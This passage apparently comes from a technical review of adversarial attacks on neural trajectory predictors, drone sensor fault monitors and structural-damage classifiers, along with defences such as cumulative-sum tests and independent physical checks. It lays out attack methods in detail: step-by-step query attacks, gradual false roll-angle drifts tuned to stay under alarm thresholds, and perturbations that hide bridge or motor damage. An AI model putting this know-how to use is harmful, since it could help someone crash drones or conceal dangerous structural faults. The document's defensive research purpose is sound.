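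Computing one such path took between 13 seconds and nearly three minutes, even with the faster of two optimisation methods, which is too slow for an attacker who has to react to traffic. Cutting the steps from 100 to 10 reduced the time to between 4 and 39 seconds but made the attack less precise. Tan and colleagues suggest preparing a library of paths in advance, although real traffic would have to match one of the prepared scenes fairly closely.

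### When the path has to be drivable

Separate limits on speed and acceleration don't guarantee that a car can follow a path. A car can't slide sideways, for example, however gentle the acceleration. Schumann, Hagenus and colleagues (2025) therefore altered the car's controls and calculated the positions from them. Their vehicle model updates the speed v and heading θ from the acceleration a and the curvature of the path κ:

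$$v_{t+1} = v_t + a_t\Delta t \qquad \theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + v_t\kappa_t\Delta t$$

The attack targeted Trajectron++, which used 1.2 seconds of movement to predict the next 1.2 seconds. The data were 1,024 left turns by 16 people in a driving simulator. The attack could change the acceleration by up to 2 m/s² and the curvature by up to 0.05 per metre, with a minimum turning radius of 5 m. A penalty kept the altered path within 0.9 m of the original.

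Schumann and colleagues also constrained what the car did after the forecast. Suppose a driver planning to turn left wants to look as if they will go straight on. If the misleading approach makes the turn impossible, the car will go straight on and the forecast will be correct. Their full method also alters the later path, keeping it close to the original turn. The table gives the results of attacks that maximised the ADE.

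| What the attack changes | ADE | Average acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.115 m | 0.5 m/s² |
| Positions | 4.045 m | 53.4 m/s² |
| Positions, with the limits of Zhang and colleagues | 3.073 m | 49.4 m/s² |
| Controls | 1.030 m | 1.7 m/s² |
| Controls, with the later path also constrained | 0.250 m | 0.9 m/s² |

Changing positions directly multiplied the error by 35, but only with accelerations of over 5 g and turns with a radius of less than 5 cm. The drivable attack multiplied it by nine, and constraining the later path reduced this to about two. The last figure probably understates the danger, because an attack that maximised the FDE under the same constraints produced an ADE of 0.581 m, five times the normal error. The attack on the ADE had therefore not found the worst path.

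The 2022 attacks may still have been possible to drive. Schumann and colleagues point out that their dataset contains collisions, which widened the limits derived from it. The sampling rate probably matters too. Their data had ten positions a second, while two of the three datasets in the 2022 study had only two. At the lower rate, the same shift in position requires a twenty-fifth of the acceleration.

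They also introduced an attack that hides a collision. The attacker's car takes a path that hits the other vehicle, while the forecast shows it passing safely. When the changes were limited to paths a car could drive, 72% of the altered paths led to a collision, but fewer than 2% of the predicted paths did. It is questionable how much of this is a weakness of the model. The largest shift in the observed part of the track averaged only 5 to 7 cm, and the forecast stayed close to the driver's original path. In effect, the car drove normally until the forecast and then turned into the other vehicle. Any predictor that sees normal driving will forecast normal driving, so a more robust network would not prevent this attack. The observer would have to leave room for whatever the other vehicle could physically do in the next second.

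*Evaluating randomized smoothing as a defense against adversarial attacks in trajectory prediction* (2026) uses the drivable attack to test a defence that combines forecasts from many randomly altered copies of the input.

### Using only the model's outputs

All of these attacks can use the model's gradient, which an outsider usually lacks. *DTP-Attack* needs only to know whether a given track produces a bad enough forecast. It works as follows:

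1. Set a criterion, such as a forecast that is on average at least 2 m to the left of the real path.
2. Try random changes to the past track until one meets the criterion.
3. Take a small step sideways, keeping about the same distance from the original track, and then a step towards the original. Reject any step that no longer meets the criterion.
4. Repeat until the track cannot get noticeably closer to the original.

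The tests used the networks Trajectron++ and Grip++ on 100 scenes from each of two city datasets, with up to 1,000 queries to the model per scene. An attack had to move the forecast 2 m sideways to make a car seem to be turning, or 3 m along the road to make it seem to speed up or slow down. The search has no physical limits, but an attack counted as successful only if the track also passed a check against a model of vehicle motion. Attacks succeeded 76% to 81% of the time against networks without a road map. They succeeded 41% of the time against the version of Trajectron++ that uses a map, compared with 78% against the same network without the map on the same data.

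Attacks that aimed for any large error raised the ADE by a factor of 1.9 to 4.2. Much of this variation comes from differences in the models' accuracy before the attack. On Apolloscape, the two networks had similar errors under attack (4.68 m and 4.23 m), but their normal errors were 1.66 m and 1.00 m, so the factors were 2.8 and 4.2.

*DTP-Attack* describes its changes to the tracks as barely perceptible and gives their mean squared error as 0.12 to 0.45 m, although a mean squared error should be in square metres. If the figures are squared, the typical change was 0.35 to 0.67 m, which is harder to call barely perceptible.

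An attacker who needs only a model's outputs would still struggle to get them from a self-driving car, because the car doesn't broadcast its predictions and the attacker couldn't drive past it 1,000 times to infer them. In practice, the attacker would need a copy of the model or a substitute. Zhang and colleagues found that 90% of tracks computed for one network also increased another's error, but the error on the second network was only 16% to 65% as large as on the first, depending on the pair.

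### How much carries over to drones

Few attacks have been tested directly on drones, and no published experiment appears to have flown a drone along a computed path to mislead another drone's neural path predictor. Tan and colleagues give the example of an intruder that flies so that a guard drone predicts it will head away from a restricted area, but their experiments use only cars. *DPAD* presents a defence for time-series data that covers attacks on a drone's path and state predictions, but it does not test one drone misleading another.

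The closest work from 2025 and 2026 is on attacks against related systems. *Meta Policy Switching for Secure UAV Deconfliction in Adversarial Airspace* (2025) uses 50 steps of PGD against a network that steers a drone around obstacles. It suggests that an attacker could reconstruct this network by observing the drone's unencrypted position broadcasts. *SpoofTrackBench* (2025) adds a false drift to a drone's recorded track and tests whether a tracking system rejects the altered positions. In both papers, the attacker falsifies data rather than flying deceptively.

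In *Remote ID Spoofing-Aware Trajectory Planning for Small Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2026), a simulated drone flies straight through delivery traffic while broadcasting a position that is always wrong by the same amount. This attack doesn't exploit a neural network. The constant offset leaves the reported speed and acceleration correct, so the false path contains no impossible accelerations. Other drones would have to compare the broadcast with radar or camera data to notice the error.

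Physical limits would probably weaken attacks by multirotor drones less than attacks by cars. A multirotor can stop, reverse, climb or move sideways, so there are more flyable paths close to any given one. It does have to tilt before it accelerates. A sideways acceleration of 2 m/s² in level flight takes a tilt of about 12°, which could warn an observer close enough to see it. Fixed-wing drones are more restricted. They have to keep moving, and a level turn at speed v and bank angle φ has a radius of:

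$$r = \frac{v^2}{g\tan\varphi}$$

A fixed-wing aircraft in a level turn at 20 m/s and a bank of 30° has a turn radius of about 71 m. An attack on a predictor of fixed-wing flight should therefore change the bank angle and thrust and calculate the track from them, as Schumann and colleagues did with a car's controls.

The road studies did not measure vertical errors. Their directional attacks push the forecast left, right, forwards or backwards, but an attack on a drone's forecast could also push it up or down. Open air has no lanes, so the minimum safe distance between two aircraft would be a better threshold for harm than half a lane width. This distance may differ between the vertical and horizontal directions.

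The lack of lanes also removes the reason for a 1 m limit on the attacker, because a drone over a field may stray by 3 m without attracting attention, whereas a car that did so would be in the wrong lane. On Apolloscape, raising the limit from 0.2 m to 1 m increased the effect on the ADE from 86% to 239%, so an attacker allowed several metres could probably do even more harm. Drones in open air also lack the road map that made Trajectron++ harder to attack. Flight corridors and the positions of buildings might partly replace it if the attacker can't alter them. The survey *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) includes an attack that corrupts the maps that path predictors use.

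Wind could hinder the attacker, but it could also help by making normal flight less smooth, which would make deceptive movements harder to detect. Zhang and colleagues' best detector, which looked for unusually variable acceleration, caught 88% of attacks but also flagged 27% of normal car tracks. Gusts would probably cause more false alarms for drones.

However, the attacker also has to fly the computed path accurately. Tan and colleagues added random noise of up to 2% of the average distance between consecutive positions to their misleading tracks. For a car that travels at 10 m/s and reports its position twice a second, this is at most 10 cm. The noise increased the average distance between the forecast and the attacker's chosen path by a factor of 1.5 to 3, though it stayed at about half a metre or less. A small drone in gusty wind may stray much further than 10 cm from its planned path.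 A test in real wind would have to measure how well the attack still works, and compare the forecast errors with those from ordinary flights in the same conditions.

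## A roll-angle monitor that follows false readings

Most of the attacks so far push a forecast away from the truth. An attacker who wants a drone to accept a false reading needs the forecast to match that reading. A roll-angle monitor is vulnerable to this because it forecasts from the same roll angles that the attacker is altering.

The monitor, from *Multivariate Regression-Based Fault Detection and Recovery of UAV Flight Data* (2020), uses an LSTM to find and replace faulty readings. In separate simulation studies from 2023, Jia and colleagues measured how often it fails in ordinary flight, and Raja and colleagues attacked it.

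### The threshold test

The monitor raises an alarm if the residual, here the gap between the roll angle yₜ measured at moment t and its forecast ŷₜ, exceeds a threshold T:

$$|y_t - \hat{y}_t| > T$$

A low threshold causes false alarms, and a high one misses faults. Suppose that normal residuals follow a bell curve around zero with a standard deviation of 1°, and that a fault adds 3° to the reading. At ten readings a second, the results would be:

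| Threshold | Normal readings flagged | Faulty readings missed | Average time between false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1° | 31.7% | 2.3% | 0.3 s |
| 2° | 4.6% | 15.9% | 2.2 s |
| 3° | 0.3% | 50% | 37 s |

The right choice depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. *Unsupervised Maneuver-Aware Acoustic Fault Detection for Autonomous Drones* (2026), which detects faults from a drone's sound, accepts false alarms on about 5% of normal recordings because a missed fault does more harm. That rate would be harder to accept in a monitor that replaces suspect readings, since it would discard about one good roll angle in twenty.

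Smoothing the residual reduces false alarms from noise. Jia and colleagues compare the threshold with a running value eₜ instead of the latest residual:

$$e_t = (1-\beta)\,|y_t - \hat{y}_t| + \beta\, e_{t-1}$$

With β above zero, a single noisy reading counts for less, but a lasting gap still shows up in full after a few readings. The threshold is the mean of the smoothed values in training plus a multiple of their standard deviation. A monitor trained only on calm flights would therefore have a low threshold and probably raise many alarms in gusty wind.

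### False alarms in turns

When a drone starts to turn, its roll angle changes at once, but the input window still holds readings from level flight. If the last five readings were close to 0° and the next is 8°, a forecast near 0° is reasonable and the residual is about 8°. The forecast catches up only as readings from the turn fill the window.

In Jia and colleagues' simulated flights, the 2020 monitor flagged 24% of normal readings overall and 79% during turns and other manoeuvres. It missed 3% of false readings overall and 17% during manoeuvres. Lag may explain these misses too, because a false reading that stays near the old angle will agree with an out-of-date forecast. Raising the threshold during turns would prevent many of the false alarms, but it would also let an attacker alter readings by a larger amount without being detected.

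Jia and colleagues attribute the false alarms mainly to lag, but judging by their own figures, lag seems to have directly caused only a minority. Their corrected monitor had a mean squared error of 0.69 in manoeuvres and 0.059 over the whole test. If both figures come from the same 1,700 readings, manoeuvres made up at most 8.5% of them, or about 145. The 2020 monitor raised about 360 false alarms. At a false-alarm rate of 79%, no more than about 115 of these can have come from those 145 readings. The rest may have occurred because the monitor replaces the readings it rejects. If it replaces a true roll angle with a lagging forecast, the wrong value enters the next window and can cause more false alarms after the turn ends.

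Their correction uses the drone's own commands. When the autopilot receives or triggers a command to turn, the monitor switches to a different source of expected values:

1. For the first three readings of the manoeuvre, it compares the roll angle with stored values, averaged from earlier flights with the same manoeuvre.
2. After that, it uses a second LSTM, trained only on manoeuvres, with those three readings as its first window.
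3. Once the lag has passed, it returns to the main LSTM.

The corrected monitor raised no false alarms and caught every false reading. Its mean absolute error in manoeuvres was 0.71, about a fifth of the earlier monitor's. The test contained about 1,500 normal readings, so the real false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 0.2%, or one false alarm every 50 seconds at ten readings a second. Jia and colleagues also seem to have chosen the threshold by comparing results on the test data, which tends to inflate the final score.

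The test injected 200 false readings at random moments, rather than a sequence designed to avoid detection. The stored values might help against such a sequence, because an attacker cannot change them by altering recent readings. But they cover only three readings per manoeuvre, and both LSTMs still rely on a window of reported roll angles.

### How false readings accumulate

Raja and colleagues tested the 2020 monitor against a deliberate attacker. They trained the LSTM on 3,000 windows from ten flight paths in the PX4 simulator, using the same ten inputs and five-reading windows as the other study. They then altered only the roll angle while the simulation was running.

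If the window contains only true readings, the forecast is close to the true angle, and the attacker can add at most about T to the next reading without causing an alarm. Once the monitor accepts that reading, the next forecast moves towards it, so the attacker can add slightly more to the following reading.

A simple model shows where this leads. Suppose that every roll angle in the window is too high by d, and that this raises the forecast by wd, where w is a number between 0 and 1. The next reading can then be too high by up to T + wd. Starting from a true window and repeating the step gives:

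$$T + wT + w^2T + \dots = \frac{T}{1-w}$$

With a threshold of 3° and w = 0.9, the hidden error can grow from 3° to 5.7°, then 8.1°, and eventually to almost 30°. If w were 1, the error could grow without limit.

In the simulation, the attack moved the reported roll angle by up to 46° in 28.9 seconds without triggering an alarm. The first 40° took 6.8 seconds. The last 6° took most of the time because each step adds less as the error approaches its limit, so the attacker has to slow down to avoid an alarm.

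The one-window attacks on the altitude predictor had to exploit the model's exact slopes, but this attack needs only a network that relies on recent roll angles. A more accurate network could be just as vulnerable if its accuracy came from following those angles more closely.

Raja and colleagues report the change in the reported angle but not how the simulated drone responded. An autopilot that acted on the false angle would roll a level drone the other way to compensate. Other sensors would then detect the drone's real movement, so the attack might be harder to hide than the 46° figure suggests.

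### Why the attack stopped at 46 degrees

The attack reached a limit because the other nine inputs were still true. These were the pitch and yaw angles, the three commands to the drone's controls, the three rates of turn and the airspeed. They all indicated that the drone had not rolled, which kept the forecast from fully following the false angle. The gap between the two therefore widened as the attack went on, until it crossed the threshold.

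The published figures imply that the network followed a fraction w of the false shift that was slightly above 0.9. At w = 0.9, the largest hidden error is ten times the threshold, compared with twice the threshold at w = 0.5. Giving the other sensors even moderately more influence would therefore make the attack much weaker.

Raja and colleagues suggest giving related sensors more weight, but warn that this may make the monitor less accurate when there is no attack. They also suggest adding inputs directly related to the roll angle, such as the roll rate, but the roll rate was already one of the ten inputs. The network probably made little use of it because, in normal flight, the last few roll angles are enough to predict the next one. Adding a sensor to the inputs does not ensure that the network will use it as a check.

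A designer can instead write the check as an explicit rule. When the pitch angle is small, the change in roll angle φ over n readings should equal the roll rate p added up over the same period:

$$\left|\,(\varphi_t - \varphi_{t-n}) - \sum_{i=t-n+1}^{t} p_i\,\Delta t\,\right| > T_\varphi$$

For a drone in level flight, a false change of 40° in roll angle over 6.8 seconds would have implied an average roll rate of 5.9° per second, while the gyroscope showed almost none. Even a gyroscope error of 0.5° per second could account for only 3.4° of the difference. This comparison does not rely on a forecast that false readings could gradually shift.

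The rule works only if the attacker edits the calculated roll angle and leaves the gyroscope alone. On most drones, the Kalman filter calculates the roll angle largely from gyroscope data, so altering the gyroscope's signal would change both sides of the comparison together. It is best to compare the roll angle with data from hardware that the same attack cannot reach.

Raja and colleagues also found that a higher threshold lets the attacker shift the angle further, as the formula predicts. They propose lowering the threshold temporarily when the residual has stayed close to it for several readings. In the simple model, halving the threshold would halve the largest hidden error. But lag also keeps the residual high during turns, so the lower threshold would often apply when false alarms are most common.

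### Adding up small residuals

A single-residual test forgets each reading as soon as it has passed. *Stability-Drift Early Warning for Cyber-Physical Systems Under Degradation Attacks* (2025) notes that such detectors respond well to sudden jumps in a drone's sensors but stay silent during a slow drift until the error is already large. *A Physics-Based Attack Detection Technique in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) contrasts the single-residual test with "stateful" tests, which keep a record of past residuals. A common one is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM:

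$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + |r_t| - b)$$

Here rₜ is the residual and b is an allowance for normal error. The monitor raises an alarm when Sₜ passes a limit. If b is 1° and the limit is 10°, an attacker who holds the residual at 2.9° will trigger an alarm at the sixth reading, while a single-residual test with a 3° threshold would never raise one. To stay hidden for long, the attacker has to keep the average residual at 1° or below. In the simple model with w = 0.9, this reduces the largest lasting error from 30° to 10°.

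*Characterization of Model-Based Detectors for CPS Sensor Faults/Attacks* (2017) derives a similar result for Kalman filters. If b is below the single-residual threshold, an attack that never raises an alarm can cause less lasting error under the cumulative sum than under a single-residual test, but it can still cause some.

Because b must exceed the average size of a normal residual, noise limits how small it can be. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *VIMU*, found that vibration made this a serious problem for gyroscopes. They had to set b so high that a false turn rate of only 0.04 radians per second (2.3° per second) could crash the drone without triggering an alarm.

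To solve this, Wang and colleagues cap unusually large residuals and then average the residuals with their signs. Suppose that noise makes the residual alternate between +0.10 and −0.10, and that an attacker adds 0.04. The residuals become +0.14 and −0.06. Their average size is still 0.10, so a cumulative sum of absolute values shows no change, but their signed average rises from 0 to 0.04. The signed average takes longer to react, so Wang and colleagues run it alongside the cumulative sum.

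### Newer monitors and deliberate attackers

The newer monitors vary in how much they depend on the readings they check. *AeroGuard* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2026) combines an LSTM with a linear model that updates itself in flight. It applies two statistical tests to the residuals, one for sudden changes and one that accumulates evidence of slow ones. In a test with 30 slow drifts and 30 normal samples, *AeroGuard* caught 27 of the drifts and raised 7 false alarms. The 2020 LSTM monitor caught 16 and raised 11 false alarms, only slightly better than guessing. On a public dataset of aircraft faults, however, the older monitor caught 102 of 105 faults, while *AeroGuard* caught 98.

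*AeroGuard* only partly applies the lesson about independent sensors, because it uses only attitude data, mainly from gyroscopes and accelerometers. The way it combines its two models could also help an attacker, because it gives more weight to whichever forecast is closer to the new reading, even if that reading is false. Suppose the true roll angle is 0° and the reported angle is 20°, and false readings have pulled the LSTM's forecast to 18° but the linear model's to only 2°. *AeroGuard* would give the LSTM 90% of the weight, for a combined forecast of 16.4° and a residual of 3.6°. A plain average of the two forecasts would leave a residual of 10°.

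Li and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test an attacker who adapts to the monitor. Their drifts followed a preset pattern, and their data on real attacks contained only two positive samples, both of which *AeroGuard* detected. They name randomised thresholds, more varied models and physical checks as possible defences against an adaptive attacker.

*MARS* (Meng, Luo and colleagues, 2025) adds small sensors that measure the speed of each rotor. The software uses these speeds to calculate the drone's thrust and turning force, then combines them with position and heading to estimate how the drone should be tilting and turning. This estimate does not use the inertial sensors (gyroscopes and accelerometers), and a cumulative-sum test compares it with their readings. Sound or electromagnetic interference that disturbs the inertial sensors does not affect the rotor-speed sensors. Adding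 more inertial sensors would not give the same protection, because one attack could disturb every sensor of the same type.

In simulations where sound disturbed the inertial sensors, a cumulative-sum test with a false-alarm rate of 1% detected 93.7% of the attack data when it used a standard estimate that itself relied on those sensors. With the independent, rotor-based estimate, it detected 99.8%, and the average time to detection fell from 0.634 to 0.024 seconds. In real flights, the average was 0.024 to 0.065 seconds, depending on the attack.

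Most of these attacks were powerful enough to crash a drone within seconds, which makes them easier to detect than a slow drift. *MARS* also did better than the standard detectors against attacks whose strength rose in a step or a ramp, but it does not describe an attacker who adjusts the signal to stay below the alarm limit. The rotor-based estimate is most accurate near hover and less accurate in fast manoeuvres, so it may be weakest in the kind of flight where the roll-angle LSTM lagged. Because the estimate needs position and heading, false satellite signals could distort it.

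Wang and colleagues designed *VIMU* to detect a deliberate attacker, who they assume knows the drone's physical properties, its commands, and the detector and its settings. In their stealthy attacks, the attacker searches for the largest false signal that keeps the detection score below the alarm limit. They report that *VIMU* identified more of these attacks than three earlier detectors. It predicts the drone's motion from its motor commands using a physical model instead of a network trained on past readings. It also holds new inertial readings in a short buffer before they can affect the estimate, and empties the buffer if an alarm sounds.

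The buffer keeps false readings from entering the next forecast immediately, as they did in the roll-angle monitor. It can help only if an alarm comes before the false readings leave the buffer. The physical model drifts slowly, so *VIMU* uses accepted sensor readings to correct it. A false signal that never causes an alarm could therefore still bias the prediction, though probably less than it would bias an LSTM whose main input is the last few roll angles.

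Attackers who know a defence can make some checks useless. *Defense-in-Depth at the Perception-Reasoning Interface of LLM-Centric Agentic UAV Swarms* (2026) tested this in a drone swarm whose sensors report how much a radio signal has weakened. One layer of the defence accepts any report within a fixed range. It stopped none of the attacks by an adversary who knew the range, because the adversary kept the false values inside it. Another layer, which checks the residual, caught all of these attacks once the false signal reached a strength that the researchers had calculated in advance. The adversary knew only about the range check, so the result does not show how the residual check would perform against someone who knew about both.

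If an attacker may control several sensors at once, agreement between them is weak evidence that their readings are correct. Tian, Li and Zhong (2026), in *Zonotope-Based Active Exposure of Stealthy Deception Attacks in Sensor-Fusion Systems*, propose that the drone add small, bounded changes to its own control commands. They use sensors known to be secure to calculate which readings would be possible after each change without an attack, and they also calculate which would be possible under each type of attack. They choose the changes that separate these two sets of readings. If the sets no longer overlap, the readings are enough to detect the attack. The method worked in simulations with stealthy attacks on a drone's satellite receiver and laser scanner, but it requires some sensors that the attacker cannot reach.

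## Hidden damage and false alarms in inspection

Inspection drones look for damage on structures such as bridges, pipelines and power lines. Each result depends on estimates of the drone's position, the structure's condition and the drone's own health. An attack on any of these estimates can hide damage or raise a false alarm. The attack methods differ because a drone estimates its own health mostly from time series, its position from both time series and images, and the structure's condition often from photographs alone.

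### What an inspection drone measures

A drone can find its position by combining satellite, inertial, camera and laser-scanner data. *Cross-Session 3D LiDAR and Camera Fusion for Robust Localization* (2026) notes that bridge undersides and tunnels often block satellite signals. In those places, the drone has to rely on its other sensors.

Many inspections assess the structure from images. In *Bridge Damage Detection from Low-Light UAV Imagery via Degradation-Aware Mixture-of-Experts Enhancement*, for example, Wang, Pu and colleagues (2026) look for bridge damage in dark drone photographs. To fool a model that works from images, an attacker would alter pixels instead of a sequence of readings.

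Other inspections require the drone to touch the structure. Veenstra, Bazzana and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Aerial Non-Destructive Testing*, made a commercial quadrotor press an ultrasonic probe against a steel air duct with about 2 newtons of force. In three flights, the probe measured a wall thickness of 3 mm, give or take 0.04 mm. The drone has no force sensor, so its software estimates the contact force from the measured acceleration, the drone's weight and the thrust of its propellers. On a 2 kg drone, a false acceleration of 1 m/s² would look like a push of 2 newtons, and the drone might register contact while still in the air. But air blocks ultrasound, so the probe would probably give no thickness reading rather than a wrong one. The software also subtracts any steady force error just before contact, so the false acceleration would have to start after that.

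Monitoring a drone's own health is a time-series problem. *A Unified Statistical Framework for Multicopter Propeller Damage Diagnosis* (2026) uses vibration signals from flight tests, and Mowla, Asadi and Sohel (2026) detect motor faults with a network that combines convolutional and LSTM layers. Sarker and colleagues list other methods that use either acceleration alone or the motors' electric current.

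### A shift of 0.3

Suppose that a monitor predicts a motor's vibration from its speed, current and temperature. It raises an alarm if the residual exceeds 1.0 mm/s.

| Situation | Reading | Prediction | Residual | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damaged, no attack | 6.2 | 5.0 | 1.2 | Yes |
| Damaged, prediction raised | 6.2 | 5.3 | 0.9 | No |
| Healthy, no attack | 5.8 | 5.0 | 0.8 | No |
| Healthy, prediction lowered | 5.8 | 4.7 | 1.1 | Yes |

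In both attacks, the attacker alters only the inputs to the prediction. The vibration reading is accurate, so a check of the vibration sensor would find nothing wrong.

Severe damage is much harder to hide. To hide a reading of 9.0, the attacker would have to raise the prediction from 5.0 to at least 8.0. An attacker who can shift the prediction by only 0.3 can still delay the alarm until the reading passes 6.3 instead of 6.0. If the vibration grows by 0.1 a month, the alarm comes three months late. That may matter little for slow wear, but a crack could grow to a dangerous size in that time.

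The same shift also causes more false alarms on healthy readings. If healthy residuals are normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 0.4, about 1.2% of them cause a false alarm without an attack. Lowering every prediction by 0.3 raises this to 4.1%.

Temperature and load change how a bridge vibrates, and *An Edge-Computing Reference Architecture for Real-Time Structural Health Monitoring* (2026) notes that these changes can hide or imitate damage. A monitor can use temperature as an input to correct for its effect, but an attacker can exploit the correction by falsifying the reading. If normal vibration rises by 0.02 per degree, a reading 15 °C too high raises the predicted vibration by 0.3. The paper's system instead sets a threshold for each bridge from data on its normal condition, and measures the false-alarm rate over a season of temperature changes. This removes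 the need to trust a thermometer, but a threshold that allows for a whole season's variation probably also lets more damage go undetected.

As a drone's battery voltage falls, the same motor command produces less lift, as it would with a chipped propeller. A monitor that corrects for voltage needs an accurate voltage reading.

### What the two errors cost

*On the vulnerability of data-driven structural health monitoring models to adversarial attack* (Champneys, Green and colleagues, 2021) treats missed damage as a more serious error than a false alarm, because the structure can deteriorate until it fails. A false alarm leads to unnecessary inspection and maintenance. *Black-box adversarial examples via frequency distortion against fault diagnosis systems* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes the same difference in factories, where a hidden fault can injure workers and a false alarm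 stops a healthy machine.

If a missed defect would cost $1 million and a follow-up inspection costs $2,000, the inspection is worthwhile whenever the chance of a defect is above 0.2%. An operator with these costs should accept many false alarms for each defect found.

In practice, people may lose patience sooner. Champneys and colleagues warn that repeated false alarms can erode confidence in a monitoring system until the system becomes useless. Suppose a survey covers 1,000 points, five of them damaged, and the monitor detects all five. At the false-alarm rates above, it would also raise about 12 false alarms without an attack and 41 with one. The share of alarms that are real would fall from 29% to 11%.

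The engineers might respond to the false alarms by raising the threshold from 1.0 to 1.3. The damaged motor's residual of 1.2 would then cause no alarm, even if the attacker had stopped altering anything.

When the alarm concerns the drone itself, a missed fault and a false alarm may be closer to equally harmful. An undetected propeller fault can cause a crash, but a false report of one can force the drone to land immediately, and a drone under a bridge may have only water to land on.

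### The Los Alamos three-storey structure

Champneys and colleagues carried out the most detailed attack on a damage monitor, using public data from a three-storey test structure at Los Alamos National Laboratory. A shaker vibrated the base while sensors recorded the force and the acceleration at each level. To simulate damage, the experimenters fitted a bumper that knocked against the structure as it swayed. A smaller gap between the two made contact more frequent and represented worse damage.

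The data cover 17 states. Eight count as damaged, with gaps from 0.20 mm down to 0.05 mm. The nine undamaged states include extra weights and columns with 87.5% less stiffness, which represent normal variation in a structure's condition. Each state has 100 recordings of 12.8 seconds, for a total of 1,700 examples.

The researchers converted each recording into frequency response functions, which show how strongly each level responds at each frequency. Damage changes the position and shape of the peaks. The conversion gave 1,640 numbers per example, and a small neural network with one hidden layer of 16 units used them to identify the state. The network correctly identified 98.60% of 500 examples that it had not trained on. It reported damage in two undamaged cases and missed none of the damaged ones. The other five mistakes confused one damaged state with another.

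For the white-box attack, Champneys and colleagues trained another network to alter any example it received. It first learned to reproduce its input unchanged. They then trained it to minimise:

$$J = L(M(x'),\, y') + \lambda \cdot \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}(x_k - x'_k)^2$$

Here x is the original example, x′ is the altered one, and n is the number of values in each, which is 1,640. The first term measures how far the classifier M is from giving the false label y′, and the second penalises changes to the signal. The false label was the normal state for every damaged example and the worst damage for every undamaged one. PGD and CW run a new optimisation for each input, but the trained network can alter new signals immediately, so it could work on a live stream.

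The attack caused 99.58% of damaged test cases to be classified as undamaged and 100% of undamaged ones to be classified as damaged. According to the abstract, the attack succeeded on every example, but one damaged case was still classified as damaged. The altered undamaged signals were almost indistinguishable from the originals. The altered damaged signals followed the original shape but differed noticeably in how much they fluctuated.

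In the black-box version, the attacker had labelled training examples and could query the classifier, but had no access to its gradients. The attack compressed each signal to ten numbers, transformed them, and expanded the result back into a signal. To find a transformation that made the classifier mislabel signals, the attacker used an evolutionary search, which repeatedly recombines the best candidates. The attack again caused errors in almost every case, but the altered signals no longer resembled the originals. Optimising single examples and choosing the best results also produced a few convincing altered signals.

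The search ran ten times, each with 100 candidates over 100 rounds, so it may have tested about 100,000 transformations. Champneys and colleagues themselves cite the argument that limiting queries easily defeats attacks that need many thousands of them.

They considered it a failure that the altered signals looked more like the false state than the true one. That makes sense for images, where a person can see what the picture really shows, but an engineer who monitors a structure may have only the recorded signal. If the signal from a damaged structure looks healthy, it could mislead the engineer as well as the classifier. Only a comparison with earlier recordings might raise suspicion, because known damage would seem to have disappeared.

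An attacker with full control of the data could hide the damage without machine learning by replaying a recording from before it occurred. Computed perturbations are more useful to an attacker who can change the signal only slightly. But Champneys and colleagues judged the similarity by eye rather than against a fixed limit on the perturbation, so it is hard to tell how much control their attack would require.

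The conditions in this experiment were very different from those on a drone. The structure stood in a laboratory, its sensors stayed in place and a shaker controlled the vibration. The network was small, and it chose between 17 labels instead of predicting a quantity. The attack also altered the frequency response functions rather than the raw accelerations they are computed from. Someone who tampered with a sensor would have to find false accelerations that produced the intended result after this computation.

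### Tests on a model bridge, bearings and a factory fan

In *Enhancing robustness of data-driven SHM models* (2024), Yang, Deng and colleagues attacked raw acceleration data, which are closer to what a drone's predictor uses. They towed a 0.3 kg model car across a 1:20 scale bridge with 18 accelerometers, first with the bridge undamaged and then with increasingly severe cracks. A network with convolutional and recurrent layers identified which of four states the bridge was in. They also trained a new classifier on the Los Alamos data. The table shows the share of correct answers.

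| Test | Los Alamos structure | Model bridge |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 99.60% | 99.51% |
| Random noise | 98.94% | 94.03% |
| BIM | 6.53% | 26.75% |
| BIM computed on a different network | 44.82% | 75.46% |
| CW | 0.00% | 1.19% |
| BIM, after adversarial training | 76.47% | 81.08% |
| CW, after adversarial training | 55.47% | 25.22% |

The BIM perturbations had about the same amplitude as the random noise, so their direction caused most of the harm. On the bridge, BIM reduced accuracy almost to the 25% expected from guessing. The transfer attack, which is the kind an outsider would probably have to use, was much less harmful.

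These figures count any wrong state as an error, including one level of damage mistaken for another, so they do not measure how often an attack hid damage. However, Yang and colleagues show one case in which the most damaged bridge was classified as undamaged. The accuracies without an attack are probably slightly too high, because they cover the whole dataset, including the training data.

The defence combines adversarial training with a term that keeps examples of the same state close together inside the network and moves different states apart. The defence reduced accuracy on clean data to 95.88% for the Los Alamos structure and 96.98% for the bridge. The CW attack still caused errors in three-quarters of cases on the bridge.

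Attacks on machine vibration signals are also relevant to a drone's motors. In 2021, *Adversarial Attacks on Machinery Fault Diagnosis* described such attacks as almost unstudied. Lee and colleagues have since shown that knowledge of the machine can make a transfer attack much stronger. Each state of a bearing produces a characteristic set of frequencies. In one dataset, healthy bearings had peaks at about 4.2 and 8.4 kHz. The transfer attack fools a substitute network and also moves the signal's frequencies towards those of the false state. This deliberately creates the resemblance that Champneys and colleagues counted as a failure.

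Lee and colleagues computed targeted attacks on one network and applied them to five others, changing each reading by up to 5% of the signal's range. On the bearing benchmark, the standard PGD attack left the average F1 score, which is 1 for perfect diagnosis, almost unchanged at 0.998, while their own new attack lowered it to 0.80. On their own bearing data, the scores were 0.87 for PGD and 0.64 for the new attack. A small test with standard PGD could therefore make a fault detector seem safe when it is not.

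Bezyrgiannidis, Polymeropoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Exposing Vulnerabilities*, interfered with a real machine instead of its data. They made five changes to a 7.5 kW fan motor in a fibre factory and recorded how a network classified the result:

| Change to the machine | Most common diagnosis |
|---|---|
| Badly fitting bearing on a worn shaft | Normal (68.7%) |
| Sensor moved 5 mm and turned about 15° | Normal (50.4%) |
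| One loose bolt in the motor's base | Cracked support (66.9%) |
| Loose bearing cap | Bearing fault (61.2%) |
| Magnet on the fan wheel | Unbalanced fan wheel (89.3%) |

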